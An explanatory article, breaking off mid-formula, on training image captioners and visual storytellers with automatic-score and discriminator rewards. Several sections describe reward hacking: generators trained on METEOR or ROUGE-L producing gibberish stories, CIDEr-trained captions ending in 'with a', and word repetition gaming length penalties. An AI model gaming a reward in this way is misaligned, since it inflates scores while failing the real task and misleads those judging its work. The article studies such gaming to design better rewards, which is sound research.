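# Adversarial reward learning for image captioning and visual storytelling

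## Captions, photo stories and training a text generator with rewards

In image captioning, a program writes a sentence that describes a picture. In visual storytelling, a newer task, it writes a story that connects a short series of photos, usually five. Researchers began using neural networks for captioning around 2014 and for storytelling about two years later. They first trained the networks to imitate human sentences, then to score well on automatic scoring formulas, but some networks learned to get high scores with bland or broken text. So from 2017 researchers tried basing the reward on a second network that learns to tell human text from machine text.

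### One photo or five

*The Steep Road to Happily Ever After* (Modi and Parde, 2019), an error analysis of storytelling systems, prints human-written captions and a human-written story for the same five museum photos. The caption for the first photo is "A woman looking at a collection of tribal masks on the wall." The story opens with "I went to the natural history museum today" and ends on the narrator's favourite exhibit, a covered wagon. Each caption describes one photo and doesn't depend on the other four, while the story adds a narrator, a day out and a preference that can't be seen in the photos.

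Storytellers also differ from one another more than captioners do. *No Metrics Are Perfect* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Adversarial REward Learning (AREL) for visual storytelling, illustrates this with a photo of two children with backpacks on a porch. All five captions mention two children, and most have them sitting or smiling together. One storyteller made them a brother and sister excited about the first day of school. Another began with a brother who would not talk to his sister, and then had them make up.

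Three collections of human text supplied most of the training material. For MSCOCO, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, paid online workers to write five captions for each photo, and 40 for each of 5,000 test photos. The workers had to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words. They could not give people names, guess what happened before or after, or report what someone might be saying. These rules exclude most of what makes a story. The training and validation sets contain more than 120,000 photos in total. For the smaller Flickr30k, Young, Lai and colleagues, in *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, collected 158,915 captions, five for each of 31,783 photos. Most of the photos show people in everyday activities.

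*Visual Storytelling* (Huang, Ferraro and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Visual Storytelling dataset, VIST. They gathered 10,117 Flickr albums with 210,819 photos of events such as birthday parties and graduations. For each album, two workers each picked at least five photos and wrote a story about them. Three more workers each chose one of those two selections and wrote a new story for it. Every album therefore has five stories, though they may not all be about the same photos. Words typical of the isolated captions include "man", "woman", "standing" and "sitting", while words typical of the stories include "went", "today" and "decided".

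A known weakness of VIST is that real albums do not keep the same characters in view. *Not (yet) the whole story* (2024), a study of how to evaluate visual stories, describes a newer dataset of movie shots that addresses this. VIST is still used, for instance in *VIST-GPT* (2025), which applies large language models to visual storytelling.

Researchers compare machine output with the human texts in these collections, which they call references. Five references cover only a few of the good answers. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, collected 50 descriptions per photo and reproduced several for a photo of a long-haired cow. Two of these are accurate but share almost no words. One person wrote that a cow is standing in a field, and another wrote "This horned creature is getting his picture taken."

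### Learning to write by imitation

The standard design of the period has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. In *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014), the encoder is a convolutional network, pre-trained to classify images, that turns the photo into a list of numbers. The decoder is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step it uses the previous word and its memory to give every word in the vocabulary a probability. The program picks a word, feeds it back in, and continues until it picks a special stop word. It can always take the most probable word (greedy decoding), draw a word at random according to the probabilities (sampling), or keep several promising partial sentences at once (beam search). For stories, Huang and colleagues ran another recurrent network over the photos in the sequence and started the decoder from that network's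 final state. The encoder and decoder together form the generator, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning.

Cross-entropy training, also called maximum likelihood training, pushes the generator to give high probability to each next word of a human text. For a human caption with words w₁ to w_T, the loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | image, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

Suppose the human's next word is "porch" and the generator gives it a probability of 0.2. That word adds 1.61 to the loss, but would add only 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. Giving probability to a good synonym doesn't lower the loss, because the loss at each step depends only on the probability of the word the human used.

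This is why the generator prefers common phrases. Different people describe similar photos differently, and the generator cannot predict which wording the next person chose, so it does best by favoring wording that recurs. Dai, Fidler and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Diverse and Natural Image Descriptions via a Conditional GAN*, explain this in terms of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A sentence's probability depends largely on whether it contains n-grams that are frequent in the training set, and once the generator has produced the start of a frequent n-gram, the rest tends to follow. Vinyals and colleagues found that their system's top caption appeared word for word in the training set 80% of the time.

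The effect was worse with stories. The first VIST system, decoding with a beam of ten, wrote "This is a picture of a dog" and similar lines for photo after photo. When Huang and colleagues switched to greedy decoding, a cruder search, the stories improved and their METEOR score rose from 23.1 to 27.8. Captions got worse under the same change. Part of the problem with stories was therefore that the system searched too thoroughly for the most probable text, and the most probable story is dull. Training is probably not the only cause of blandness. Ghandi, Pourreza and Mahyar (2022), in *Deep Learning Approaches on Image Captioning*, blame vague captions on the architecture, which squeezes the whole image into a single vector.

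Cross-entropy training has a second defect, exposure bias. The generator learns by continuing text written by humans, but in use it has to continue its own. After one odd word, the preceding text is unlike the text it was trained on, so errors accumulate.

### What the automatic scores count

Paying people to judge every caption from every experiment would be too expensive, so researchers score text with formulas. Four are the most widely used in this literature. A made-up example shows how they differ. A model generates "two kids sit on the porch", and the reference caption is "two young kids on a porch".

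*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced **BLEU** for machine translation. BLEU measures precision, the share of the machine's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It limits the credit for a repeated word to the number of times that word occurs in a single reference, takes a geometric mean over n-gram lengths, and lowers the score of text that is too short. In the example, four of the six single words match but no two-word runs do, so BLEU-4, the usual version with runs of up to four words, is zero. BLEU works better over a whole test set than on one sentence.

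**ROUGE-L** comes from research on summarisation. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In this example, the series is "two kids on porch", which is four of the six words in each text. The score combines precision with recall (the share of the reference that the machine's text covers) and gives recall more weight.

**METEOR** pairs the words of the two texts one to one. It counts exact matches, shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases, so "child" can match "kid". It combines precision and recall, and applies a penalty if the matched words are split into many separate pieces, as in the example.

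**CIDEr** measures how close a caption comes to the consensus of the references. It weights each n-gram by how often it occurs in the sentence and how rare it is across the dataset, so "porch" counts for much more than "on". In a set of 100,000 images, an n-gram that occurs in the references of half the images gets a rarity weight of log 2, or 0.7, while one that occurs in the references of only 100 images gets 6.9. CIDEr represents each text as a vector of these weights and averages the cosine similarity between the machine caption's vector and each reference's, for n-grams of one to four words.

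These formulas track human opinion of captions to a degree. Vedantam and colleagues asked people which of two captions was closer to the way most people describe a photo. CIDEr's scores matched the majority's choice 82% of the time, compared with 90% for a new group of people. When both captions came from machines, which is the comparison that matters for measuring progress, CIDEr's match rate fell to 72%.

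The formulas are much less reliable as a measure of how good a text is. Vinyals and colleagues reported a BLEU-4 of 27.7 for their system on MSCOCO and 21.7 for humans (papers often multiply these scores by 100). But on photos from the related Flickr8k collection, human raters gave the machine's captions 2.37 out of 4 and the human ones 3.89. Dai and colleagues found two human captions that fit the same tennis photo about equally well. "A man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court" had a CIDEr score of 3.53, while the caption about a man getting ready to serve had 1.03. The n-grams that imitation training favours also raise the score.

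The link between automatic scores and human judgment is even weaker for stories. Huang and colleagues had five judges rate each of 3,000 VIST stories and found that the ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with METEOR and 0.08 with BLEU. People wrote all of those stories, and a narrow range of quality can lower a correlation, but 0.08 is close to no relation. Modi and Parde later found that many sensible machine-written stories had a CIDEr or BLEU-4 score of exactly zero.

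### Turning a score into a training signal

Researchers who judge a generator by CIDEr may also want to train it on CIDEr, but ordinary training can't do this directly because the score depends on a finished string of words. A tiny change in the network's weights either leaves the string as it was or changes a word, so the score has no smooth slope to follow. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, got round this with REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from reinforcement learning. The generator samples a complete text, treating each word as an action, and receives a reward at the end. The rewards were BLEU and ROUGE-2, a relative of ROUGE-L that counts two-word sequences. Because the generator trains on its own words, the method also deals with exposure bias.

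Write s for the sampled text, p(s) for its probability, r(s) for its reward and b for a baseline. The gradient of the loss is

∇L = − E[(r(s) − b) ∇ log p(s)],

where E is the average over samples. In practice one sample per photo stands in for the average. Training steps against this gradient, which makes a sampled text more likely when its reward exceeds b and less likely when it falls short. The baseline does not change the gradient on average, provided it does not depend on the sample: the probabilities of all possible texts always sum to one, so the terms in b cancel. What a good baseline does is cut the noise.

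*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) uses the reward of the generator's own greedy caption for the same photo as the baseline. Self-critical training (SCST) therefore compares the reward of each sampled caption with that of the caption the system would write in normal use.

If a sampled caption has a reward of 0.9 and the greedy caption has 0.7, the difference is +0.2, and every word of the sample becomes somewhat more likely. At one step, for example, the generator might give "porch" a probability of 0.20 and "steps" 0.80, and the sample might contain "porch". For the sampled word, the gradient on the raw score, before conversion to a probability, is the reward difference times (probability − 1), which is −0.16 for "porch". For any other word, it is the reward difference times the probability, which is +0.16 for "steps". One update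 with a step size of 1, far larger than anyone would use, raises the probability of "porch" from 0.20 to about 0.26. If the sample had a reward of only 0.5, the probability would have dropped to about 0.15. Without the greedy caption's reward as a baseline, that same sample would have raised it to about 0.36, and training would have needed better samples to outweigh the increase.

The method adds little computation, because the baseline needs only one extra pass through the network. With CIDEr as the reward, Rennie and colleagues raised the best CIDEr score on the MSCOCO test server from 104.9 to 114.7. Later variants include *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020), which changes the baseline to reduce the noise further. Formula scores are still used as rewards, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) provides a faster implementation of BLEU for this purpose.

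The gradient does not require r to be a good measure of text, so training can raise an automatic score without improving the text, or while making it worse. This is called metric gaming, and the designers of the formulas knew the danger. Papineni (2002) wrote that BLEU's penalty for short text "prevents cheating". Vedantam and colleagues foresaw that systems tuned to CIDEr might produce high-scoring sentences that people would judge poor, and they published CIDEr-D, a version that is harder to game. It keeps the word endings that CIDEr strips off, penalises captions whose length differs from the reference's, and gives no credit for repeating an n-gram more often than the reference does. These precautions did not end metric gaming, and a generator that Wang and colleagues rewarded with METEOR learned to produce high-scoring gibberish.

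The alternative is to learn r from examples. A discriminator is a network that receives a text, usually together with the image, and outputs a number that should be high for human text and low for generated text. Dai and colleagues used this number as the reward for captions and called their discriminator an evaluator. Wang and colleagues built a related reward network for stories. The generator and discriminator train in turns, each on the other's latest output. A learned reward doesn't require a word-for-word match with a reference, so the caption about the horned creature could in principle score as well as the one about the cow in the field.

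A learned reward may be harder to game than a fixed score, because outputs that fool the discriminator are then used to train it. But the generator is still trained to maximize the discriminator's score, and a sentence can pass as human-written while describing the photo incorrectly.

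## Experiments that used automatic scores as the reward

The effect of training on automatic scores depended on the score and the task. Training on METEOR or ROUGE-L made stories nonsensical, while training on BLEU or CIDEr hardly changed them. This training did less harm to captions. CIDEr training raised most of their scores but shrank the vocabulary, and some CIDEr-trained generators ended their captions just before the last noun.

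### Four rewards for one storyteller

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, on VIST. They trained a story generator with cross-entropy and then with policy gradients, using one of four scores as the reward. The generator's design and the photos stayed the same, so large differences in the results come from the reward. The table gives the scores on the test set of 5,050 photo sequences.

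| Training | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 62.3 | 38.2 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| BLEU reward | 62.1 | 38.0 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| METEOR reward | 68.1 | 35.0 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 58.1 | 18.5 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| CIDEr reward | 61.9 | 37.8 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

Using METEOR as the reward raised the METEOR score by 5.4 points but lowered CIDEr from 8.7 to 1.2. Using ROUGE-L raised the ROUGE-L score by 4.1 points but lowered both BLEU-4 and CIDEr to zero. The stories were nonsense. One from the METEOR-trained generator opens "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and continues "They were to be a of the." The ROUGE-L-trained generator wrote "we the was a . and to the ." five times in a row, apparently once for each photo.

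Some scores did not reflect the damage. The METEOR-trained stories scored higher than the cross-entropy stories on METEOR and BLEU-1, and slightly higher on ROUGE-L, so a researcher who checked only these three scores would have reported an improvement.

A string of function words can do well on ROUGE-L because the metric allows gaps between matching words. For example, the human story about the first day of school includes the sentence "The brother and sister were ready for the first day of school." Compare it with a sensible output, "the kids were excited about starting class", and the string above, "we the was a and to the". Both have seven words, but the sensible output matches only "the" and "were" in order, while the nonsense string matches "the", "and" and a second "the", so it scores higher.

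With P for precision and R for recall, the score is

F = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P),

where β is usually 1.2 in captioning. The sensible sentence has P = 2/7 and R = 2/12, which gives 0.20. The nonsense has P = 3/7 and R = 3/12, which gives 0.30.

Most English sentences contain some of these function words, so a string that cycles through them will find matches in almost any human-written text. Content words are less likely to match, because the storyteller could have written "kids", "children" or "brother and sister". ROUGE-L also takes the best result over the references, so the string has to fit only one of them well. CIDEr gives such common words almost no weight, which is why the same stories scored zero on it.

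METEOR penalizes scattered matches, which is probably why the METEOR-trained story kept a few stock phrases, such as "had a great time" and "a lot of", and why its BLEU-4 score fell by half instead of to zero.

### Sensible stories with a score of zero

Using BLEU as the reward raised BLEU-4 only from 13.7 to 13.9, and using CIDEr lowered CIDEr from 8.7 to 8.1. Wang and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs, so changes this small may be chance. These rewards gave the generator little to learn from. This is not metric gaming in the strict sense, because neither score clearly rose.

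Like Modi and Parde, Wang and colleagues found many sensible stories that scored close to zero, in their case on BLEU-3 and CIDEr. One begins "I had a great time at the restaurant today. The food was delicious." The story is repetitive and dull, but it makes sense and suits the photos. In the human story printed with it, the writer praises the chicken, the greens and a colourful display of fruit. The two texts share a few words and two word pairs, "of food" and "food was", but no sequence of three words, so the BLEU-3 score is zero.

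Such a reward is of little use for policy gradient training. Suppose the generator samples two stories for the restaurant photos, the one above and a string of random words, and both score zero. If the baseline is also zero, the difference between reward and baseline is zero for both, and neither story changes the generator, even though the first is better. The gradient becomes useful only when a sample repeats a longer run of words from a reference, which is rare in stories.

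CIDEr is also poorly suited to stories because it relies on the references roughly agreeing. Five people tell different stories about the same album, so a story close to one of theirs is still far from the other four. Human judges saw no improvement either, and mistook the CIDEr-trained stories for human ones less often than they did the cross-entropy stories.

### The same experiment on captions

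Rennie and colleagues had already made a similar comparison on MSCOCO captions, using self-critical training with each of the four scores.

| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr reward | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| BLEU reward | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
| METEOR reward | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

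Each score was highest when it served as the reward, as with METEOR and ROUGE-L on stories. But three of the four rewards also raised all the other scores. ROUGE-L training, which had ruined the stories, raised CIDEr by almost seven points on captions. This is probably because the references for a caption are much more alike than those for a story. If most people who describe a photo of a tennis match write "tennis", the generator can safely use the word, and it adds more to the reward than another "the" would.

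METEOR was the exception. Using it as the reward raised the METEOR score by 1.8 points but lowered CIDEr by more than ten, and BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L also fell. Rewarding METEOR therefore worsened results on both tasks, at least by the other scores.

Training with CIDEr as the reward improved the other scores the most overall. Rennie and colleagues also tried rewards that combined several scores, but none did better overall than CIDEr alone, and they then concentrated on CIDEr. The best-documented problems with captions are therefore problems with CIDEr.

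### Captions that end in "with a"

The version of CIDEr in these experiments was CIDEr-D, which Vedantam and colleagues had designed to resist gaming and which Chen and colleagues adopted for the MSCOCO test server. For one reference and one n-gram length, its formula is

10 · exp(−(l_c − l_r)² / 2σ²) · [min(g_c, g_r) · g_r] / (‖g_c‖ ‖g_r‖).

Here l_c and l_r are the lengths of the caption and the reference, σ is 6, and g_c and g_r are the vectors of n-gram weights. The exponential is the length penalty, and the minimum is the limit on repeated n-grams. A caption two words shorter than the reference keeps 95% of its score, and one six words shorter keeps 61%. CIDEr-D and plain CIDEr rank captions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

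The safeguards weren't enough. Rennie and colleagues found that fragments such as "with a" and "and a" produced most of the gain in CIDEr-D at first. This follows from how the score is calculated. Suppose a generator has written eight words it is fairly sure of, and the references are ten words long. Adding "with a" removes the length penalty. The two words are so common that they hardly affect the rest of the calculation, and they raise the score slightly if a reference contains them. Adding a noun is riskier, because rarer words have large weights and a wrong one lowers the score. The generator can therefore score higher by stopping just before the noun. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) gives a similar explanation for the caption "a little girl holding a cat in a of a".

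Rennie and colleagues report that they eliminated the problem by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word. A caption that stops at "with a" then contains "with a" followed by the marker, a sequence that human captions do not contain.

Other groups still got captions that broke off mid-phrase. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained captioners on CIDEr with public code for self-critical training, and 46.4% of their basic model's captions ended this way. The share was 43.7% for a model with attention, which lets the decoder focus on different parts of the photo, and 72.7% for that same model on the MSCOCO test server. One such caption, "A tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1, well above the average. The public code may not have counted the end marker.

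Nearly half of the attention model's gain from CIDEr training came from the few meaningless words in these broken endings. The model scored 95.1 on CIDEr after cross-entropy training and 105.7 after CIDEr training, but the score dropped to 100.8 when Guo and colleagues cut off the bad endings.

To prevent bad endings, Guo and colleagues restricted the generator's choices during training. It could pick a word only if that word and the two or three before it formed a sequence that occurred at least five times in the training captions. This left 56 options per step on average instead of more than 9,000. The bad endings disappeared, and CIDEr was 102.0. In 1,000 comparisons, volunteers preferred the restricted model's caption 400 times and the ordinary CIDEr-trained one 251 times, and called the rest equal. When a small language model chose the permitted words instead, CIDEr reached 105.9, again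 without bad endings. The generator could therefore score that well without broken sentences, though the researchers also changed the training by having it learn only from the best of ten samples.

CIDEr-D has a different weakness with longer descriptions. Its length penalty depends on the number of missing words, regardless of the reference's length. That suits MSCOCO captions, which average 10.5 words and vary little in length. *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) used Portuguese descriptions of Instagram photos, which average 37.8 words and vary widely in length, with only one reference per photo. If a reference has 38 words, a good description of 20 words keeps about 1% of its CIDEr-D score.

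Generators trained with CIDEr-D as the reward learned to lengthen their captions by repeating words. One described a photo as "foto aérea aérea aérea da cidade de Florianópolis" ("aerial aerial aerial photo of the city of Florianópolis"), then listed houses repeatedly. CIDEr-D gives no extra credit for the repeated words, but they still count towards the caption's length. The same happened in English when dos Santos and colleagues kept only the longest reference for each MSCOCO photo. One generator wrote of "a yellow and yellow boat" on a beach "next to a boat".

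CIDEr-R, which Dos Santos and colleagues proposed as a replacement for CIDEr-D, scales the length penalty to the length of the reference and penalises repetition directly. Training on it gave shorter descriptions without the repetition, though the description of the aerial photo now placed it in Brasília. The researchers also wrote 15 test cases, each with a correct and an incorrect caption. CIDEr-R scored the correct caption higher in only four cases, and CIDEr-D in one.

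### Higher scores from fewer words

Metric gaming can also produce captions that are complete and grammatical but blander than before. Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Semantic Alignment for Improved Image Captions*, measured how much of its vocabulary a generator used on the MSCOCO test photos. CIDEr training raised CIDEr from 101.6 to 116.1, averaged over four runs, and cut the share of the vocabulary used from 9.2% to 5.1%, or from about 930 different words to about 515 out of 10,096.

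Dognin and colleagues suggest that training on n-gram matches leads to "vanilla sentences" because it discourages departures from the style of the references. They also scored how well each caption fitted its photo, using a separate model trained to match about a million images with their captions. That score barely changed, from 0.186 to 0.184, even though CIDEr rose by 14.5 points.

CIDEr can encourage bland captions even though it gives rare words more weight, because a rare word helps only if a reference contains it. *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of "a dog curled up asleep on a cushion". The caption is correct and more specific than usual, but it scored 38.7, while a baseline model's caption for the same photo scored 133.3. A score that also takes the image into account rated the specific caption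 slightly higher. With CIDEr as the reward, training would push a generator away from the better description.

Luo (2021) compared training methods in *Goal-Driven Text Descriptions for Images* and found that reinforcement learning also made captions less diverse when a model wrote several for the same photo.

Captions with factual mistakes can also get high CIDEr scores. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017) found that CIDEr was the best of the usual scores as a reward for video captions, including in human evaluation. But some wrong captions sampled during training scored highly, because a caption can share most of its n-grams with a reference and still get the main action or object wrong. The paper proposes using a second network to estimate whether the reference implies the caption, and lowering the reward when it probably does not. For still images, later measurements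 showed more object hallucination after self-critical training.

### Combining two scores

SPICE was designed to score content instead of wording. It parses the caption and the references into lists of objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and compares the lists. Its scores match human ratings more closely than the older scores do, which made it an attractive reward.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained a captioner with SPICE as the reward, and it produced long, rambling sentences. For a photo of a fire engine, it wrote "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and kept adding buses and streets until it reached the 30-word limit. SPICE gives little weight to grammar, and according to *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning*, it also allows duplicate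 entries in its lists.

Liu and colleagues used this result to distinguish two requirements for a good score. It should be high for captions that people like, and people should like the captions that score highly. SPICE meets the first requirement but not the second. Comparing a score with human ratings of existing captions checks only the first, because those captions rarely include the odd sentences that a generator learns to produce when trained on the score.

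They therefore added CIDEr to SPICE with equal weight and called the sum SPIDEr. CIDEr discouraged the rambling, while SPICE rewarded mentions of the right objects. For the same photo, the new generator wrote "a red fire truck is on a city street."

Liu and colleagues used human raters to compare SPIDEr training with cross-entropy training and with a reward that mixed BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE-L. Three raters judged each caption for 492 photos as bad, okay, good or excellent. After cross-entropy training, 38% of the captions were okay or better. Both rewards did significantly better, so training on automatic scores improved the captions in the raters' judgment, even though such scores can be gamed. SPIDEr beat the mixture by four percentage points, although the mixture did better on every standard score. Raters found 87% of human-written captions okay or better, far more than for any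 of the systems.

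## How an image captioner is trained against a discriminator

In 2017 two research groups replaced scores such as CIDEr with a reward from a discriminator, and a third group did the same in 2018. All three discriminators receive both the photo and the caption. An ideal discriminator of this kind gives a low reward to any caption that the generator uses much more often than people do, even if the caption is true. The designs differ in what the discriminator judges and how its score is used to train the generator. In the one direct comparison, using the score as a reward made training more stable than backpropagating gradients through the words.

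The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced them and tested them on images. In that paper, the generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. A conditional GAN gives both networks further information, which in captioning is the photo.

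An image generator can be trained directly on the discriminator's gradients, because a slight change in a pixel slightly changes the discriminator's estimate. A word can't be changed slightly, so Dai and colleagues used policy gradients, as other researchers had done to optimize CIDEr.

### A generator with noise and an evaluator without references

The generator of Dai and colleagues is an ordinary captioner, except that its recurrent network receives a random vector z along with the photo's features. The vector has 1,024 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Different vectors should produce different captions of the same photo, and a larger variance makes the captions more varied. For one baseball photo, one vector produced "a baseball player holds a bat up to hit the ball", and another produced a caption about a white bat and a blue uniform.

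The evaluator, their discriminator, has the same kinds of components as the generator but its own weights. A convolutional network turns the photo I into a vector f(I). A recurrent network reads the caption S and turns it into a vector h(S) of the same length. The evaluator takes the dot product of the two vectors (it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results) and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

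r(I, S) = σ(⟨f(I), h(S)⟩), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A dot product of 2 gives a score of 0.88, zero gives 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12. To score well, a caption's vector has to point in roughly the same direction as the photo's. The formula uses no reference captions, so once the evaluator has been trained on human captions, it can score a caption of a photo that nobody has described.

If the evaluator learned only to separate human captions from generated ones, it could rely on style and largely ignore the photo. A fluent sentence about something else might then earn a high reward. Dai and colleagues therefore added human captions of other photos as a further group to reject. They took the idea from *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016), in which the discriminator learned to reject real images paired with the wrong text. For each photo, the evaluator maximises

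E_human[log r] + α · E_generated[log(1 − r)] + β · E_other[log(1 − r)].

The first term raises the scores of human captions of this photo, and the second lowers those of generated captions. The captions in the last term are just as fluent as those in the first, so the discriminator can tell them apart only by checking them against the photo. Dai and colleagues tuned the weights α and β, which balance the terms, on validation data but do not give their values.

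### Which captions earn a high reward

The loss determines what an ideal evaluator would reward. Take one photo and one particular caption. Let p be the probability that a person describing this photo writes the caption, q the probability that the generator writes it, and s the probability of drawing it from the captions of other photos. Only part of the loss depends on the score r of this caption:

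p log r + (αq + βs) log(1 − r).

The slope of this expression is p/r − (αq + βs)/(1 − r). At the maximum the slope is zero, so p(1 − r) = (αq + βs)r, and therefore

r = p / (p + αq + βs).

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same step to derive the version without mismatched examples, p / (p + q).

The reward therefore measures how much more typical a caption is of what people write about this photo than of what the generator writes or what people write about other photos, rather than how good the caption is in itself.

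The example below uses two human captions that Dai and colleagues print for one baseball photo. The generic one is "a baseball player swinging a bat at a ball", and the specific one is "the umpire stands over a catcher as the batter swings". The probabilities are made up, and α and β are both ½.

| Caption and situation | p | q | s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, overused by the generator | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
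| Specific, rarely used | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Generic, used as often as people use it | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.66 |
| Specific, overused by the generator | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 |

Both captions are true, and in this example people write the generic one ten times as often as the specific one. The generic caption still earns a reward of only 0.12 at first, because the generator produces it fifteen times as often as people do. Policy gradient training then makes the generic caption less likely and the specific one more likely. Once the generator produces the generic caption only as often as people do, that caption's reward rises to 0.66.

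An n-gram score could not do this. CIDEr compares a caption with the references and does not use q, so the generic caption scores the same whether the generator writes it once or for every baseball photo. Dai and colleagues report a CIDEr score of 2.21 for the generic caption and 0.82 for the specific one. Their trained evaluator reversed the order, scoring the generic caption 0.48 and the specific one 0.82. It also reversed CIDEr's order for two captions of a skateboarding photo, but not for the two tennis captions, where it scored the stock phrase 0.69 and the caption about the serve 0.67. The three photos were hand-picked, so they illustrate the formula but do not test it.

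Counts over a whole test set are better evidence. *Speaking the Same Language* (Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2017) compared a captioner trained by imitation with one trained against a discriminator, on 5,000 photos. The imitation-trained captioner wrote "a baseball player swinging a bat at a ball" for 37 photos, while the other wrote it for two. The count for "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink" fell from 44 to one. The count for a caption about a man riding a wave fell less sharply, from 54 to 20.

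The last row of the table shows why the evaluator has to keep training. If it stopped after the second row, the generator could get a reward of 0.80 by writing the umpire caption every time. An updated evaluator lowers that reward as q rises. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), which trains a small language model to imitate a larger one, similarly found that the small model was writing excessively long answers after about 300 steps with a frozen discriminator, while training stayed stable for thousands of steps with a discriminator that kept updating.

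### When generated captions become as common as human ones

As q approaches p, the reward approaches

1 / (1 + α + βs/p).

If the caption hardly ever describes other photos, s/p is close to zero and the reward is close to 1/(1 + α), or about 0.67 in the example, whether the caption is common or rare. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in the original GAN the discriminator's output is ½ everywhere once the generator matches the data. Policy-gradient training relies on differences in reward, so it has no signal at that point. The reward level is also a poor measure of progress, because it depends on how well the current evaluator can separate the two kinds of text.

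The mismatched captions leave a remaining difference. Suppose the generator uses two captions exactly as often as people do, but one of them is also common for other photos. That caption has a larger s/p and therefore a lower reward, and the generator gains by using it less than people do. Gong and Xia (2018), in *Generate the corresponding Image from Text Description using Modified GAN-CLS Algorithm*, analysed the equivalent loss for image generation, with both weights at ½. They found that training settles at

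q = 2p − s,

instead of at q = p. For a caption with p = 0.02 and s = 0.03, the generator would end up at 0.01, half the human rate. Substituting this q into the formula for r gives ½ for every caption, so no difference in reward remains. The result cannot hold exactly where s is more than twice p, because q would be negative, but it shows the direction of the push. The loss asks for captions that are somewhat more specific to the photo than human captions are.

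All this assumes that the evaluator has access to the true probabilities. In practice, it is trained on about five human captions per photo, and most sentences never occur twice. It has to score a new caption by how closely it resembles other captions, so p, q and s describe kinds of captions more than exact sentences. A caption that resembles human ones in the features the network has learned can receive a high reward even if no person would write it.

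### Scoring a caption before it is finished

The evaluator can score only complete captions, so a score of 0.3 for a ten-word caption does not show which word lowered it. Dai and colleagues found that training on the final score alone was very slow and that the gradients weakened along the sequence of words.

They solved this with Monte Carlo rollouts, a technique that *SeqGAN* (2016) had used to train text generators without images. At each step, the generator takes the words so far, adds a possible next word and completes the caption 16 times by sampling. The evaluator scores all 16 completions, and their average serves as the reward for the word:

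V(w₁, …, wₜ) ≈ (1/16) Σₖ r(I, w₁, …, wₜ followed by completion k).

Suppose the photo shows a tennis player about to serve and the generator has written "a man". If the completions after "getting" score 0.6 on average and those after "holding" score 0.3, training raises the probability of "getting" relative to "holding" at that step, even if the sampled caption makes a mistake six words later. The average over 16 completions is also less noisy than a single score. A copy of the generator, fixed at the start of each round of updates, writes the completions, so the rewards do not shift during the round.

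The method requires a lot of computation. For a ten-word caption, the generator has to produce about 150 completions, and the evaluator has to score them all. Dai and colleagues also generated whole paragraphs, using one recurrent network to plan the sentences and another to generate the words. To keep the computation for rollouts manageable, they froze the planning network after imitation training.

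Before the two networks train against each other, the generator trains by imitation for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and the evaluator trains on the three-part loss for five. They then alternate, one update each, on batches of 64.

Dai and colleagues use the evaluator again when the system generates its final captions. Their beam search keeps the partial captions with the highest expected reward instead of the most probable ones. They report that this worked better but give no figures for the difference. This search complicates their comparisons with ordinary captioners, because it may account for part of any improvement over them.

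### A discriminator that judges five captions together

Shetty and colleagues developed their method at about the same time. Their discriminator receives a photo with a set of five captions and estimates the probability that people wrote the set, so it can detect repetition directly. In the formula above, p is now the probability for the whole set. People almost never write the same sentence five times for one photo, so such a set has a p and a reward close to zero, however good the sentence. When Shetty and colleagues gave the discriminator one caption at a time instead, the captions became less diverse than those of a captioner trained by imitation.

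Inside the discriminator, a recurrent network turns each caption into a vector, and learned projections of these vectors provide the basis for comparison. For each pair of captions, the network computes

exp(−‖Kᵢ − Kⱼ‖₁),

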